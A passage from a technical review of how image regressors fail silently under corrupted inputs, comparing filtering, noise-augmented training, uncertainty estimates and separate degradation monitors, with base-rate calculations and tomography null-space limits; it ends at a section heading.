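Chodavarapu advises users of the manuscript-dating model to filter out impulse noise first but reports no test of this, and Razzaq and Zhao suggest median filters for bearing sensors. The advice is sensible, but a cleaner input doesn't guarantee a better prediction. *Denoised but Not Improved* (2026), a study of brain recordings, found that improving signal quality can conflict with improving predictions. A denoiser gets a higher quality score for preserving every fluctuation in the reference signal, including differences between people and recording sessions that make the classifier's task harder. The study therefore recommends reporting at least one score on the final task, with the rest of the system unchanged. For a regressor, that means reporting error and coverage.

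Filtering also changes the inputs, even clean pages, so a network trained on unfiltered pages receives data unlike its training data. The manuscript model's error more than tripled under mild blur, and a median filter's smoothing could have a similar effect. The developer can avoid this mismatch by applying the same filter to the training and calibration data. A switching filter reduces the mismatch because it leaves most clean pixels unchanged.

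Filtering can't restore what the noise destroyed. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) examines this principle for classifiers. A denoised image is computed from the noisy one, so it can't contain more information about the label. The equivalent for a regressor concerns the variance that remains after the best possible use of the input. If $x'$ is the noisy input and $D$ the filter, then

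$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid D(x'))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x')\big].$$

On average, an ideal regressor would be at least as uncertain after filtering as before. Real regressors can still benefit from filtering, because a network trained on clean inputs makes poor use of noisy ones. But filtering may also make the reported uncertainty too low. After heavy noise and heavy filtering, a page may look clean even though many of its strokes are missing or guessed. A variance head trained on clean pages may then report the same uncertainty as it would for a clean page. The denoiser by Laine and colleagues estimates how uncertain each restored pixel is, but an ordinary regressor receives only the restored image.

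Filtering can also hide a failing sensor. An operator who sees speckles on a scan can tell that something is wrong with the scanner. If software removes them before anyone sees the image, the fault can get worse unnoticed until the filter can no longer remove them all. Keeping the raw image and a count of replaced pixels avoids this with little overhead. Spikes also inflate a signal's standard deviation, much as slow noise did in the seizure detectors, so a spike filter should run before any step that divides the signal by its standard deviation.

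A proper test of the advice needs four conditions: clean and noisy inputs, each with and without the filter. Comparing results with and without the filter shows how much it harms performance on clean inputs and how much it helps on noisy ones. The test should report the mean error, mean reported uncertainty and coverage for each condition, and repeat the noisy conditions at several noise levels. For example, filtering might cut the manuscript model's error from 200 years to 60 but leave its intervals at ±35 years. That would be a large improvement, but the failure would still be silent because the intervals would understate the remaining error.

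The closest regression studies each ran part of this experiment. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) used the PilotNet network to predict steering angles from road images. It compared the error on images of clear weather, light rain and heavy rain, and on rainy images from which another network had removed the rain. With the rain removed, the predicted angles were close to those for clear weather. The four conditions don't include clear images passed through the rain remover, so they don't show whether filtering increases the error when there is no rain.

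*HyBattNet* (2025) compared four filters with unfiltered data for predicting how many charging cycles a battery has left. A Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a smooth curve to each stretch of the signal, did best, with a root mean square error of about 170 cycles. Stretches that were too short left noise in the signal, and the researchers chose a length of 191 samples as the best balance between noise and distortion. This comparison supports filtering against ordinary measurement noise. It did not compare clean inputs with artificially damaged ones, so it doesn't show how the filter would perform during a sensor fault.

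*DnNP* (2026) comes closest to testing the uncertainty. It uses a neural process, a network that takes a few known points on a curve and predicts the rest with an uncertainty band. The researchers added noise to the input positions, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5, on artificial curves whose height typically changes over a distance of about 0.5. When a neural process was trained and tested on the noisy positions, its predictions moved further from the true curve as the noise grew. A neural process that learned to denoise the positions had a lower negative log-likelihood than this one at every noise level.

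The improvement in negative log-likelihood is encouraging because this measure penalises both large errors and uncertainty of the wrong size. But it doesn't separate the two, so a more accurate fit could account for the whole improvement. The curves are also far simpler than photographs, and the noise moved every input a little instead of replacing a few.

### What a regressor can learn from noisy training data

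Noise augmentation adds artificial noise to some or all of the training inputs and leaves their labels unchanged. This tackles the problem at its source. A variance head gets no training signal at inputs that never occur in the training data, and augmentation makes noisy inputs occur there. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training with the Gaussian loss leads to

$$\mu(x') = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x'], \qquad \sigma^2(x') = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x')$$

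for noisy inputs $x'$ as well as clean ones.

What a network learns from noisy inputs depends on how much information survives the noise. A lightly speckled page still shows which book it comes from, so the network can learn to ignore the speckles and keep its predicted variance low. If the noise hides the writing completely, the best the network can do is predict the average date and report the full spread of the labels as its uncertainty. That prediction is useless, but a user can tell from the high variance not to rely on it.

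Training on noisy inputs can improve a regressor's uncertainty estimates only if the regressor produces them. A network trained only on squared error learns a better estimate of the mean but no estimate of its error. Basic split conformal intervals need noisy examples in the calibration set, and even then they have the same width for every input. If half the calibration inputs are clean and half are noisy, and the errors on clean inputs are all small, a 90% interval can cover 100% of the clean cases but only 80% of the noisy ones. Average coverage is still 90%, which hides the shortfall on noisy inputs.

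The training set may not need much noise. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify small photographs, varying the share of noisy training images from 0% to 100%. For salt-and-pepper noise, most of the improvement on noisy test images came from making just 10% of the training images noisy. Going beyond 10% helped little more and tended to worsen results on clean images. They ran every setting ten times, so the pattern is fairly dependable for this classifier, but predicting a date or a depth may be more sensitive to lost detail than choosing between ten categories.

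### When training noise and test noise differ

The best evidence on regressors comes from *PDEInvBench* (Goel, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026), which tests networks that estimate a physical constant, such as a fluid's viscosity, from snapshots of the system in motion. One set of experiments replaced 20%, 50% or 75% of the pixels with black or white, both in training and in testing, and compared the combinations.

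Error was lowest when the training and test noise levels matched. Networks generally handled test noise at or below their training level, but error rose more sharply above it. Training on clean data gave the worst results on noisy inputs. Training at a 50% noise level was the best compromise across all test levels, though every network trained on noisy inputs was less accurate on clean inputs than one trained without noise.

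This pattern may arise because a correction learned at one noise level can become an error at another. Salt-and-pepper noise reduces the average contrast of an image by the fraction $p$, and a network trained on noisy images can learn to correct for this. If it learned at $p = 0.2$, it divides the contrast by 0.8. At a test level of 0.5, only half the contrast is left, so the network recovers $0.5/0.8$, or about 63%, of the true value. A network trained at 0.5 and given a clean image makes the opposite mistake and doubles the contrast. Real networks do more than correct contrast, and Goel and colleagues did not test this explanation.

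By contrast, once training included a moderate amount of low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail, the error hardly changed with the strength of the filtering in the test. Goel and colleagues suggest that this is because such filtering leaves the coarse structure of the image intact. Robustness is therefore easier to learn for some types of damage than for others, which fits the manuscript model's different responses to blur and impulse noise.

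They also found that giving the networks the rates of change across the image, as well as the image itself, improved accuracy on clean inputs but made the networks less robust to noise. Taking differences between neighbouring pixels amplifies isolated spikes. With pixels $1/64$ apart, a spike of height 1 changes the estimated slope next to it by 32, while the slope of a smooth wave of height 1 that spans the image is at most about 6.3.

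The networks in this study output a single number without an uncertainty, so we can't determine whether their failures would have been silent. The study does show that noise is dangerous when it is stronger than any in the training data.

### Noise training compared with filtering

*Learning from Noise* (Kowalczyk, Jeziorek and Kryjak, 2025) directly compares filtering with training on noisy inputs, but for classification rather than regression. It uses recordings from event cameras, in which each pixel records an event only when its brightness changes. The noise consists of false events at random places and times, so, like impulse noise, it is isolated and unrelated to the scene.

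They trained networks on the original recordings, on recordings with one fixed noise level, and on recordings with a random noise level for each example, sometimes zero. They tested every network at a range of noise levels, with and without each of three filters. The nearest-neighbour filter, the simplest, deletes any event with no other event nearby in space and time. EDnCNN uses a neural network to judge each event, and DIF compares an event's timing with recent activity around it. The table shows a convolutional network's average accuracy at telling cars from other objects.

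| Training data | No filter | Nearest-neighbour filter | EDnCNN filter | DIF filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 58.6% | 68.9% | 79.9% | 74.9% |
| One fixed noise level | 78.9% | 87.5% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Varied noise levels | 91.7% | 89.5% | 82.7% | 88.5% |

Filtering greatly helped the network trained on the original recordings, but training with varied noise helped more. Combining the two gave worse results than noise training alone, because filters delete some genuine events along with the false ones. The same was true of two other kinds of network, although on one dataset the best filter for each network worsened the results by less than one percentage point. Graph networks, which treat events as connected points, were a partial exception, since the two milder filters improved their results on two of the three datasets.

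Training at a fixed noise level gave poor results at other levels, as in the fluid experiments. The convolutional network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across the test levels, compared with 0.4 when the training noise varied. Training with varied noise lowered accuracy on noise-free recordings by at most about 1% on average compared with training on filtered data.

The comparison favours noise training over filtering when a developer can retrain the network and knows the type of noise. It is weaker evidence for regressors, because a network that slightly misjudges a car's outline can still classify it as a car, while a similar mistake could shift an estimated distance. Kowalczyk and colleagues also measured accuracy but not confidence, so the remaining errors could have been silent.

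### Is it a problem if noise no longer raises the uncertainty?

Training on noisy inputs can remove the rise in uncertainty that would have revealed the noise. Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, studied networks that label each pixel of a satellite image with a crop type. They added Gaussian noise to some fields, covering 17.5% of the pixels on average, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when a network spreads its probability over several labels and low when it favours one.

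The accuracy score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas. A standard network scored 64.8 on clean images and 59.8 on noisy ones. A network trained with the same level of noise scored 64.3 on noisy images, close to the standard network's score on clean ones. Training with a noise level that didn't match the test images was also better than training without noise.

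Before noise training, some noisy fields stood out in the entropy map even where the network had labelled them correctly. After noise training, the entropy over noisy pixels approached that over clean ones. The networks could identify noisy areas well only when the test noise was much stronger than the training noise.

This is correct behaviour if the uncertainty is meant to estimate the error. A network that labels noisy fields as accurately as clean ones should be equally confident about both, and the earlier high entropy over correct labels was a false alarm. But an operator who relied on the entropy to find faulty sensors has lost a useful signal. That operator needs a separate check on the input, because a regressor shouldn't have to report a wide interval around an accurate prediction just to show that the camera is dirty.

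Noise slightly stronger than in training is more worrying. In the fluid experiments, error rose sharply once the test noise exceeded the training noise. In the satellite images, uncertainty revealed the noise only when the noise was far above the training level. A regressor with both patterns would have a range of noise levels where its error had grown but its uncertainty had not. No experiment has established that any regressor has such a range, since the two studies concern different tasks and types of noise. A developer can look for one by continuing the stress test well beyond the strongest training noise and checking coverage at each step.

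### Corruptions nobody anticipated

Filtering and noise training both require the developer to guess which corruptions will occur. A median filter removes isolated impulses but does not help with a heavily compressed scan, and training on impulses gives a variance head no examples of compression. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021), a study of video classifiers, points out that developers can often predict at least one type of corruption but not all of them. It therefore matters how far training on one type protects against others.

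Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) report in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training image classifiers on noisy inputs improved their performance on corruptions absent from training. They used Gaussian noise and speckle noise, which grows with pixel brightness, and carefully adjusted the strength of the noise. The classifiers matched the best earlier results on the ImageNet-C benchmark.

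Amorim and Proença (2026) report a much less encouraging result with a regressor in *AnalogDepth*. Small racing drones often send video by analogue radio, which adds flicker and horizontal bands. The bands cause Depth Anything 3, a large network that estimates distances from images, to detect structure on blank walls. To isolate the noise, they clamped a drone in front of a plain surface and subtracted the typical frame from each video frame. They then trained copies of the network with three kinds of noise added to clean images: the recorded noise, ordinary Gaussian noise with the same variance, and Gaussian noise filtered to have the same average frequency spectrum.

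Averaged over six test flights, the original network had a depth error of 0.405. Training with ordinary Gaussian noise of the right strength left it at 0.405. Training with noise that matched the recorded spectrum reduced it to 0.363, and training with the recorded noise reduced it to 0.305, with improvements on every flight. Matching the spectrum gave less than half the benefit of the recorded noise because it did not reproduce the sharp bands.

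The two results don't necessarily conflict. Rusak and colleagues tuned the strength of their noise, while Amorim and Proença fixed it to match the recordings, so stronger or weaker Gaussian noise might have done better. The drone noise also has a spatial pattern that independent noise lacks. But a developer who had trained and tested with Gaussian noise would have had no reason to expect trouble from the radio link.

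A fairer test leaves one corruption out of training and uses it only for evaluation. Ladislaus and colleagues did this in their heart-murmur experiments, training on Gaussian, pink and uniform noise and withholding salt-and-pepper noise. In a regressor, coverage under the withheld corruption would give at least a rough idea of how an unexpected one might affect coverage.

Identifying the corruption first and choosing a suitable filter doesn't solve the problem either. *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* (2026) tested a classifier that assigns each image to one of four types of noise. One version was over 99% accurate at the noise strengths in its training data but only 39.7% accurate at strengths in between. On images with none of the four types of noise, the classifier still gave its chosen label an average probability of 0.929, so a filter chosen from that label would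 be wrong and the probability would give no warning.

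## Can a separate monitor catch what the reported uncertainty misses?

A separate monitor can catch many corrupted inputs that reported uncertainty misses. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison, using networks that draw boxes around objects in photographs. Its monitor, which assesses the photograph without using the boxes, missed 9% of severely corrupted photographs, while alarms based on the networks' box uncertainty missed at least 74%. But monitors are worse at predicting which unusual inputs will produce large errors. The main tests on regression also cover only hidden objects and clean images, not impulse noise.

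### Why a monitor needs its own information

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the reported standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ exceeds a limit $\tau$. If a corruption turns $x$ into $x'$ but leaves the distribution of reported uncertainties unchanged, then

$$P\big(\sigma(x') > \tau\big) = P\big(\sigma(x) > \tau\big) \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

If $\sigma$ has the same distribution on clean and noisy pages, an alarm based on $\sigma$ that stops 5% of clean pages also stops 5% of noisy ones, which is no better than stopping pages at random. Changing the alarm's threshold doesn't help, and neither does any other calculation that uses only $\sigma$. A useful monitor needs a signal that changes when the input is damaged.

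The two tasks also conflict, because a regressor should ignore harmless noise and a monitor should respond to it. When Becker and colleagues trained a detector's own layers only to recognise damage, detection accuracy fell greatly, and training them for both tasks still reduced it measurably. Their main design therefore puts the monitor in a separate branch and leaves the detector unchanged. A separate branch can also still flag a faulty sensor after training on noise has made a network confident on noisy inputs, as happened with the crop-mapping networks.

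### Checking the quality of the input

The simplest monitors calculate a quality measure directly from the pixels. The developer records this measure for clean inputs and sets a limit that only a small share of them, such as 5%, would exceed.

A count of isolated black and white pixels would detect salt-and-pepper noise well. At a replacement rate of 10%, the noise changes about 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a manuscript patch, far more than the number of isolated pixels a clean page is likely to contain. But the count would miss blur and most random-valued impulses. A sharpness check with only a lower limit can favour noisy pages, as the manuscript study's filter for blurry patches probably would.

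General quality scores are meant to cover many kinds of damage. Becker and colleagues tested BRISQUE, a standard score that needs no clean copy for comparison. They measured how well it separated clean from corrupted photographs using AUROC, the chance that a random corrupted photograph gets a higher damage score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. BRISQUE's AUROC was 0.75 at the mildest severity and 0.83 at the strongest. The quality score from ARNIQA, a learned model of perceived image quality, reached only 0.60 at the strongest.

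These checks don't use any information about the regressor, so they can reject a grainy photograph on which it would predict accurately and accept a clean-looking one on which it would predict poorly.

### Measuring the distance from clean inputs

A feature-space monitor compares an input's internal features with those of clean training images. It might measure the distance to the nearest training examples or estimate how common such features are in the training data. As with a quality score, clean validation data determine the threshold for flagging an input. The method fails under feature collapse, when the network maps corrupted inputs to nearly the same features as clean ones.

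Ordinary feature distances also respond to content. A clean photograph of an unusual scene may lie further from the training data than a noisy photograph of a common one. Becker and colleagues designed their monitor to ignore content as far as possible:

1. It takes features from several layers of the detector and compresses them into a vector $z$ of length 1.
2. In training, the researchers damage two different photographs with the same random sequence of corruptions, such as blur followed by compression. The training loss pulls the two vectors together and pushes vectors for other kinds of damage away.
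3. The average vector for clean training photographs becomes the reference $\mu$.
4. The damage score for a new photograph is its cosine distance from the reference, $S(x) = 1 - z(x)^{\top}\mu$.

The monitor raises an alarm when $S(x)$ exceeds a limit set on clean photographs. It needs no examples of detector failures, but changing the camera may require a new limit.

The table compares this monitor with other signals on everyday photographs under a mixture of corruptions. The last column gives the share of photographs corrupted at the highest severity that each signal misses when its limit rejects 5% of clean ones.

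| Signal | AUROC, mildest | AUROC, strongest | Missed, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box uncertainty (entropy, RetinaNet) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Detection confidence (RetinaNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 53% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.66 | 0.79 | 66% |
| Histograms of internal activations | 0.64 | 0.86 | 40% |
| Classifier trained to separate clean from damaged | 0.85 | 0.90 | not reported |
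| Degradation monitor (YOLOv10) | 0.89 | 0.97 | 9% |

A detector predicts box coordinates as continuous numbers, so its box uncertainty is the part closest to regression. The detectors in this comparison output variances for those coordinates. For one of them, a version of DETR, a measure of the total spread had an AUROC of only 0.32 for telling corrupted photographs from clean ones at the strongest severity, so the corrupted photographs usually had less reported box uncertainty.

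The monitor did especially well on the two corruptions that the manuscript model handled worst, the benchmark's impulse noise and JPEG compression, with an AUROC above 0.998 at every severity. Another version of impulse noise was harder to detect at its weakest setting, with an AUROC of 0.80. The corruptions used in training came from a collection that also includes impulse noise and compression, so these were not completely new.

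Real weather was harder to detect. On three sets of driving photographs, the monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 for heavy snow, heavy rain and dense fog. Adding artificial weather to the damage used in training raised the range to 0.72–0.97. Without this extra training, the monitor was hardly better than guessing on light snow.

A developer can use the score to detect corrupted inputs, but not to estimate the size of the error. Under the benchmark's impulse noise, the average distance tended to fall slightly as severity increased, although the monitor still separated noisy photographs from clean ones almost perfectly. Across 120 other test conditions, the monitor's AUROC and the detector's loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 but a linear correlation of only 0.41. A developer therefore can't simply widen a regressor's intervals in proportion to the score.

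The design should also work for regression, since the damage score uses features rather than boxes. A developer could attach the same branch to a network that predicts dates or depths, but would need a new test to find out whether its alarms identify large errors. In the object detector, the monitor took 0.67 milliseconds per photograph and increased total processing time by about 4%.

### Making small changes to the input

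A regressor should give nearly the same answer when someone flips a photograph or adds a little noise, if the change doesn't affect the correct answer. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to estimate uncertainty in existing networks. The method runs a network several times with small changes and uses the variance of its outputs as the uncertainty estimate.

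Mi and colleagues tried three kinds of change: flipping or rotating the image and reversing the operation on the output, adding noise to the network's internal features, and switching some of those features off at random. None requires retraining, and the flips and rotations don't require access to the network's internals. To use the variance as a monitor, a developer would use clean inputs to set an alarm limit, but Mi and colleagues tested only how well the variance ranked errors.

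They also derived what a small variance does and does not imply. Let $Z$ be the prediction under a random change, $Y$ the truth and $C = |\mathbb{E}[Z]-Y|$ the error of the average prediction. Since $|Z-Y|$ is at most $|Z-\mathbb{E}[Z]| + C$, an error of at least $t$ requires $Z$ to lie at least $t-C$ from its own average. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

$$P(|Z-Y| \ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{(t-C)^2}, \qquad t > C.$$

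The variance does not measure $C$, which is unknown during use. Suppose a model's date for a manuscript is wrong by 200 years on average, but small changes to the page move it with a standard deviation of 2 years. The bound limits the chance of an error above 220 years to 1%, but it allows an error of 200 years, which consistency checks miss because the estimate is stable.

On clean indoor photographs, adding noise to a depth network's features gave a correlation of 0.71 between each image's average uncertainty and its average error. Monte Carlo dropout gave 0.47, but it was at a disadvantage because the network had dropout only near its output. For individual pixels, the correlation with added noise was only 0.29. These figures use each method's best-performing settings.

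On image enlargement, the better method depended on the network. Flips and rotations gave a correlation of 0.93 for one network and 0.36 for another, while a trained variance output gave 0.48 and 0.62 for the same two networks.

The changes also have to suit the task. Mi and colleagues did not rotate indoor photographs by 90 degrees, because a depth network relies on the floor being at the bottom. Rotation would have added a new source of error instead of testing the original prediction.

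### Comparing the prediction with geometry or another sensor

Some regressors predict quantities that must fit together. Pose estimation, for example, determines an object's position and orientation from a photograph. A network locates several known points on the object, called keypoints. A geometric algorithm then finds a pose that places the object's three-dimensional keypoints as close as possible to those locations.

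Chan (2026), in *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, uses the remaining mismatch as a warning. For keypoint $k$, the mismatch is

$$r_k = \hat{t}_z\,\|\hat{x}_k - \hat{x}_k^{\text{proj}}\|,$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ is the predicted location, $\hat{x}_k^{\text{proj}}$ is the location implied by the estimated pose, and $\hat{t}_z$ is the object's estimated distance, which corrects for apparent size. Chan combines these values with the distances between keypoints and the network's confidence in each one. A logistic regression turns them into a probability that the pose is wrong, and the developer chooses the alarm limit on labelled examples.

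Chan tested the method on 1,214 photographs containing eight partly hidden objects. A rotation error above a threshold of either 5 or 10 degrees counted as a failure. Chan trained the classifier on a fifth of the photographs and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times with a different fifth for training each time.

| Method | AUROC, errors above 5° | AUROC, errors above 10° | Time per photograph |
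|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest keypoint confidence | 0.66 | 0.80 | 330 ms |
| Conformal keypoint regions | 0.71 | 0.82 | 2,030 ms |
| Keypoint consistency and confidence | 0.83 | 0.91 | 374 ms |

Much of the improvement in this comparison came from learning how to combine the keypoint confidences, rather than from the geometry. When Chan gave the same logistic regression all the confidences but no geometry, the AUROC was already 0.80 for errors above 5 degrees and 0.88 for errors above 10. Adding geometry raised it by another two or three percentage points.

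A wrong pose can also pass the geometric check. If a corruption shifts all the keypoints to positions that fit another possible pose, every $r_k$ is close to zero. The results on hidden objects don't establish how well the monitor handles corruption, because hiding an object often disturbs only some of its keypoints, while noise or blur may disturb all of them. The method also has no direct equivalent for a network that outputs a single date.

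A second sensor can check a prediction even when the prediction has no internal geometry. For example, a car could compare the distance estimated from its camera with a radar measurement. If the two differ by less than 3 metres on 99% of clean drives, a gap of 15 metres should trigger an alarm. The check doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong, and it misses failures that affect both in the same way.

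### Predicting how well the model is working

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, trained a monitor to estimate, from a single photograph, how much accuracy a model has lost, which an alarm alone doesn't show. They applied 17 corruptions to labelled photographs and measured how a person detector's precision (the share of reported people who are really there) and recall (the share of people found) changed with its confidence threshold. The monitor, a small network, learned to predict these curves from the detector's internal features and works without labels during use.

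Across clean photographs and the 17 corruptions, the predicted precision–recall curves differed from the measured ones by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 when always predicting the average curve. Choosing the detector's threshold from the predictions raised its mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.641 to 0.660, close to the 0.662 that the best threshold for each condition would have given. Under impulse noise, the score rose from 0.447 to 0.486, still far below the 0.86 on clean photographs, because a better threshold can't recover detections that the noise has destroyed.

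The researchers also left out one type of corruption at a time and tested the monitor on it, with only one training run per test. The table gives the average difference from the measured precision–recall curve.

| Corruption | Included in training | Left out of training | Always predicting the average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.229 |
| Fog | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.181 |
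| Glass blur | 0.051 | 0.161 | 0.099 |

The monitor handled unseen Gaussian noise well, probably because three similar kinds of noise remained in the training data. It did worse than the average curve on glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels. Other blurs remained in training, but they harmed the detector less, so the monitor may have treated glass blur as a milder blur. This error is dangerous because it makes the detector appear more reliable than it is.

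In fog, using the monitor lowered the F1 score from 0.810 to 0.806, even when the training data included fog. Fog had reduced the detector's accuracy only a little, and the original threshold of 0.264 was already close to the best value of 0.277. The monitor lowered the threshold to 0.220 on average, and the extra false detections outweighed the extra people found. The loss was small, but it shows that a monitor can make a working system worse by reacting to corruption that does little harm.

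The predictions also needed calibration before they could be used to limit false detections. Becker and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 per photograph. Thresholds based directly on the predictions exceeded it in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After calibration on labelled photographs, the thresholds stayed within the limit in all 18, but that doesn't guarantee they will under new corruptions.

For a regressor, the same method could predict the mean absolute error or the coverage. Let $p(w \mid z)$ be the probability, given the features $z$, that the input comes from condition $w$. The expected error is then

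$$\widehat{\text{MAE}}(x) = \sum_w p(w \mid z)\,\text{MAE}_w.$$

If a monitor gave a manuscript page a 70% chance of having impulse noise, where the MAE is 200 years, and a 30% chance of being clean, where the MAE is 5.4 years, the expected error would be about 142 years. That would be more useful to a curator than a simple alarm. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the list of conditions, as the glass-blur test shows. The experiments also covered only object detection.

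### How rare corruption changes the value of an alarm

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when corruption is rare. Let $N$ be the number of inputs, $\pi$ the share that are corrupted, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate on clean inputs. Then

$$\text{missed} = N\pi(1-d), \qquad \text{clean inputs rejected} = N(1-\pi)f.$$

Suppose an archive scans 10,000 pages and its monitor performs as well as Becker and colleagues' degradation monitor did at the highest severity, with $d = 91.25\%$ and $f = 5\%$.

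| Share of pages corrupted | Corrupted pages caught | Corrupted pages missed | Clean pages rejected | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 91 | 9 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 912 | 88 | 450 | 67% |

At the mildest severity, the same monitor missed 26% of corrupted photographs, so the 9 missed pages in the middle row would become 26. An alarm based on the best of the box uncertainties would miss 74 pages even at the strongest severity.

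Some corrupted pages would also have received good dates. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pages are corrupted, that the damage ruins the date on only 60 of them, and that the monitor rejects corrupted pages at the same rate whether or not their dates are usable. About 5 ruined dates then get through, and the monitor rejects about 37 corrupted pages with usable dates as well as the 495 clean pages. This count excludes large errors on clean pages, which a damage monitor isn't designed to catch.

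Accuracy is also a misleading measure of a monitor when failures are rare. In Chan's tests, only 43 of the 1,214 poses for a toy-sized drill had rotation errors above 10 degrees. The monitor classified 96.2% of the poses correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 96.5%.

Corruption often affects many inputs in a row, which makes it easier to detect. A failing scanner damages page after page, so the archive can count the alarms in the last 20 pages. If each clean page independently has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, 10 or more alarms would occur by chance in only about one in 90 million groups of 20 pages. At the detection rate above, a persistent fault would almost always trigger at least 10. Pages from one book are not independent, so the archive would have to check how often its own clean scans reach that threshold.

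### What should happen after an alarm?

The simplest response is to abstain. This is enough for a catalogue, where a blank date does little harm. A moving car can't simply stop estimating distances, so it needs another source of information or a safe way to slow down and hand over control.

Taking the input again works if the fault is temporary. A second transmission may remove random bit errors, but a second photograph from the same camera will contain the same stuck pixels. Repeated attempts also weaken the monitor. If it misses a persistent fault 8.75% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes is

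$$1 - 0.9125^4 \approx 31\%.$$

The system should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep a record of earlier alarms, even if the last attempt passes.

Becker and colleagues also suggest preprocessing the image or switching to another model. An archive could apply a median filter or use a regressor trained on noisy pages. The archive would have to test the whole procedure, because a filtered page can pass the monitor's check even though the lost writing has not been restored. Switching to a second sensor avoids this problem if that sensor does not have the same fault.

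Sending the case to a person is practical only if that person has enough time and information. In the example with 1% corruption, the archive would have to review 586 of 10,000 pages. Reviewers should see the original page and the reason for the alarm, since a predicted date with a narrow interval could bias their judgement. They may be unable to date a badly damaged page, so the procedure needs an option to leave the date blank.

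### Which monitors are in use, and which are only proposals?

Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving system has an alert for degraded operation. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator was investigating the system's performance in poor visibility, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Electrek's reporting. The investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras.

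The regulator was also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the alert, which switched its colour from red to yellow and removed the sound. A monitor can detect a problem and still fail to protect anyone if the driver doesn't notice the warning. But the investigation was still open and had not established that the alert contributed to the crashes. It also concerned a complete driving system rather than a single regressor.

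Official guidance was at an earlier stage when Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, reviewed it. Valentin found that almost no certification processes existed for deep learning in safety-critical systems. The documents in the review are mainly plans, research reports and early guidance:

- In aviation, the European regulator EASA published a roadmap in 2020 and a first guidance paper for the simplest class of machine-learning applications in 2021. The US regulator, the FAA, published a report in 2022 on a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway and the uncertainty of that estimate.
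- In driving, eleven car-industry companies published shared safety principles in 2019. These include allowing the vehicle to start a handover to the driver, but they are industry principles, not law.
- In medicine, a device that makes screening decisions on its own had received approval in 2018. It used machine learning but not deep learning, and Valentin does not describe a required run-time monitor.

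Valentin proposed further checks for regressors that estimate an aircraft's position on a runway. These include checking calibration separately for different kinds of input and withholding part of the training data to test for feature collapse. The proposed system would also compare several deliberately different networks to detect unfamiliar inputs. These were suggestions for future certification, and aircraft makers were not required to follow them.

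## Which silent failures can no monitor see, and can they be predicted?

No monitor can detect an error that leaves all the data it receives unchanged. In experiments with simulated X-ray scans, Gianni could predict fairly well which errors of this kind a system would miss, mostly from which part of the object the X-rays didn't reach. The manuscript-dating model's failure under impulse noise is different because the noise visibly changes the page, so a suitable monitor could detect it.

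### Errors that leave the measurements unchanged

Gianni's experiments use computed tomography, which reconstructs a slice through an object from X-rays sent through it at many angles. If $x$ is the list of true pixel values, the matrix $A$ describes how much each pixel contributes to each ray, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the measurements are

$$y = Ax + \varepsilon.$$

From these, a system estimates $q$, the average X-ray absorption inside a small disc, and reports a 95% interval for it. To imitate a region that X-rays can't reach, Gianni removed every ray that crossed the disc, which left 2,891 of the 3,840 rays. The system then has to infer the contents of the disc from the rest of the slice and from what similar slices usually contain.

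Suppose that the disc contains a piece of metal, which changes the pixel values by $\delta$. No remaining ray crosses those pixels, so $A\delta = 0$ and

$$A(x+\delta) + \varepsilon = Ax + \varepsilon.$$

The measurements are the same with and without the metal. The estimate, the interval and every diagnostic depend only on the measurements, so they stay the same. Only the true value of $q$ changes, and it may now lie outside the interval. An extra diagnostic can't detect this change unless it uses new measurements. This holds for any system, including a neural network. If the system uses random numbers, its outputs can vary from run to run, but their distribution is the same with and without the metal.

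The changes with $A\delta = 0$ form the null space of $A$, which can exist even when no region is hidden. For example, a sensor that measures only the sum of two pixels gives 8 for both (3, 5) and (5, 3). *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) separates false structure that conflicts with the measurements from false structure in the null space. Forcing a reconstruction to agree with the measurements can correct the conflicts but has no effect on the null space. *Hamiltonian dynamics for stochastic reconstruction in emission tomography* (2026) derives the same limit for two of its own diagnostics.

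Gianni calls an error "blind" if it makes a prediction fail silently. Gianni's alarm combines nine diagnostics, most of which measure how well the reconstruction fits the measurements. Gianni set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary calibration slices would trigger the alarm.

### The probability of a blind error

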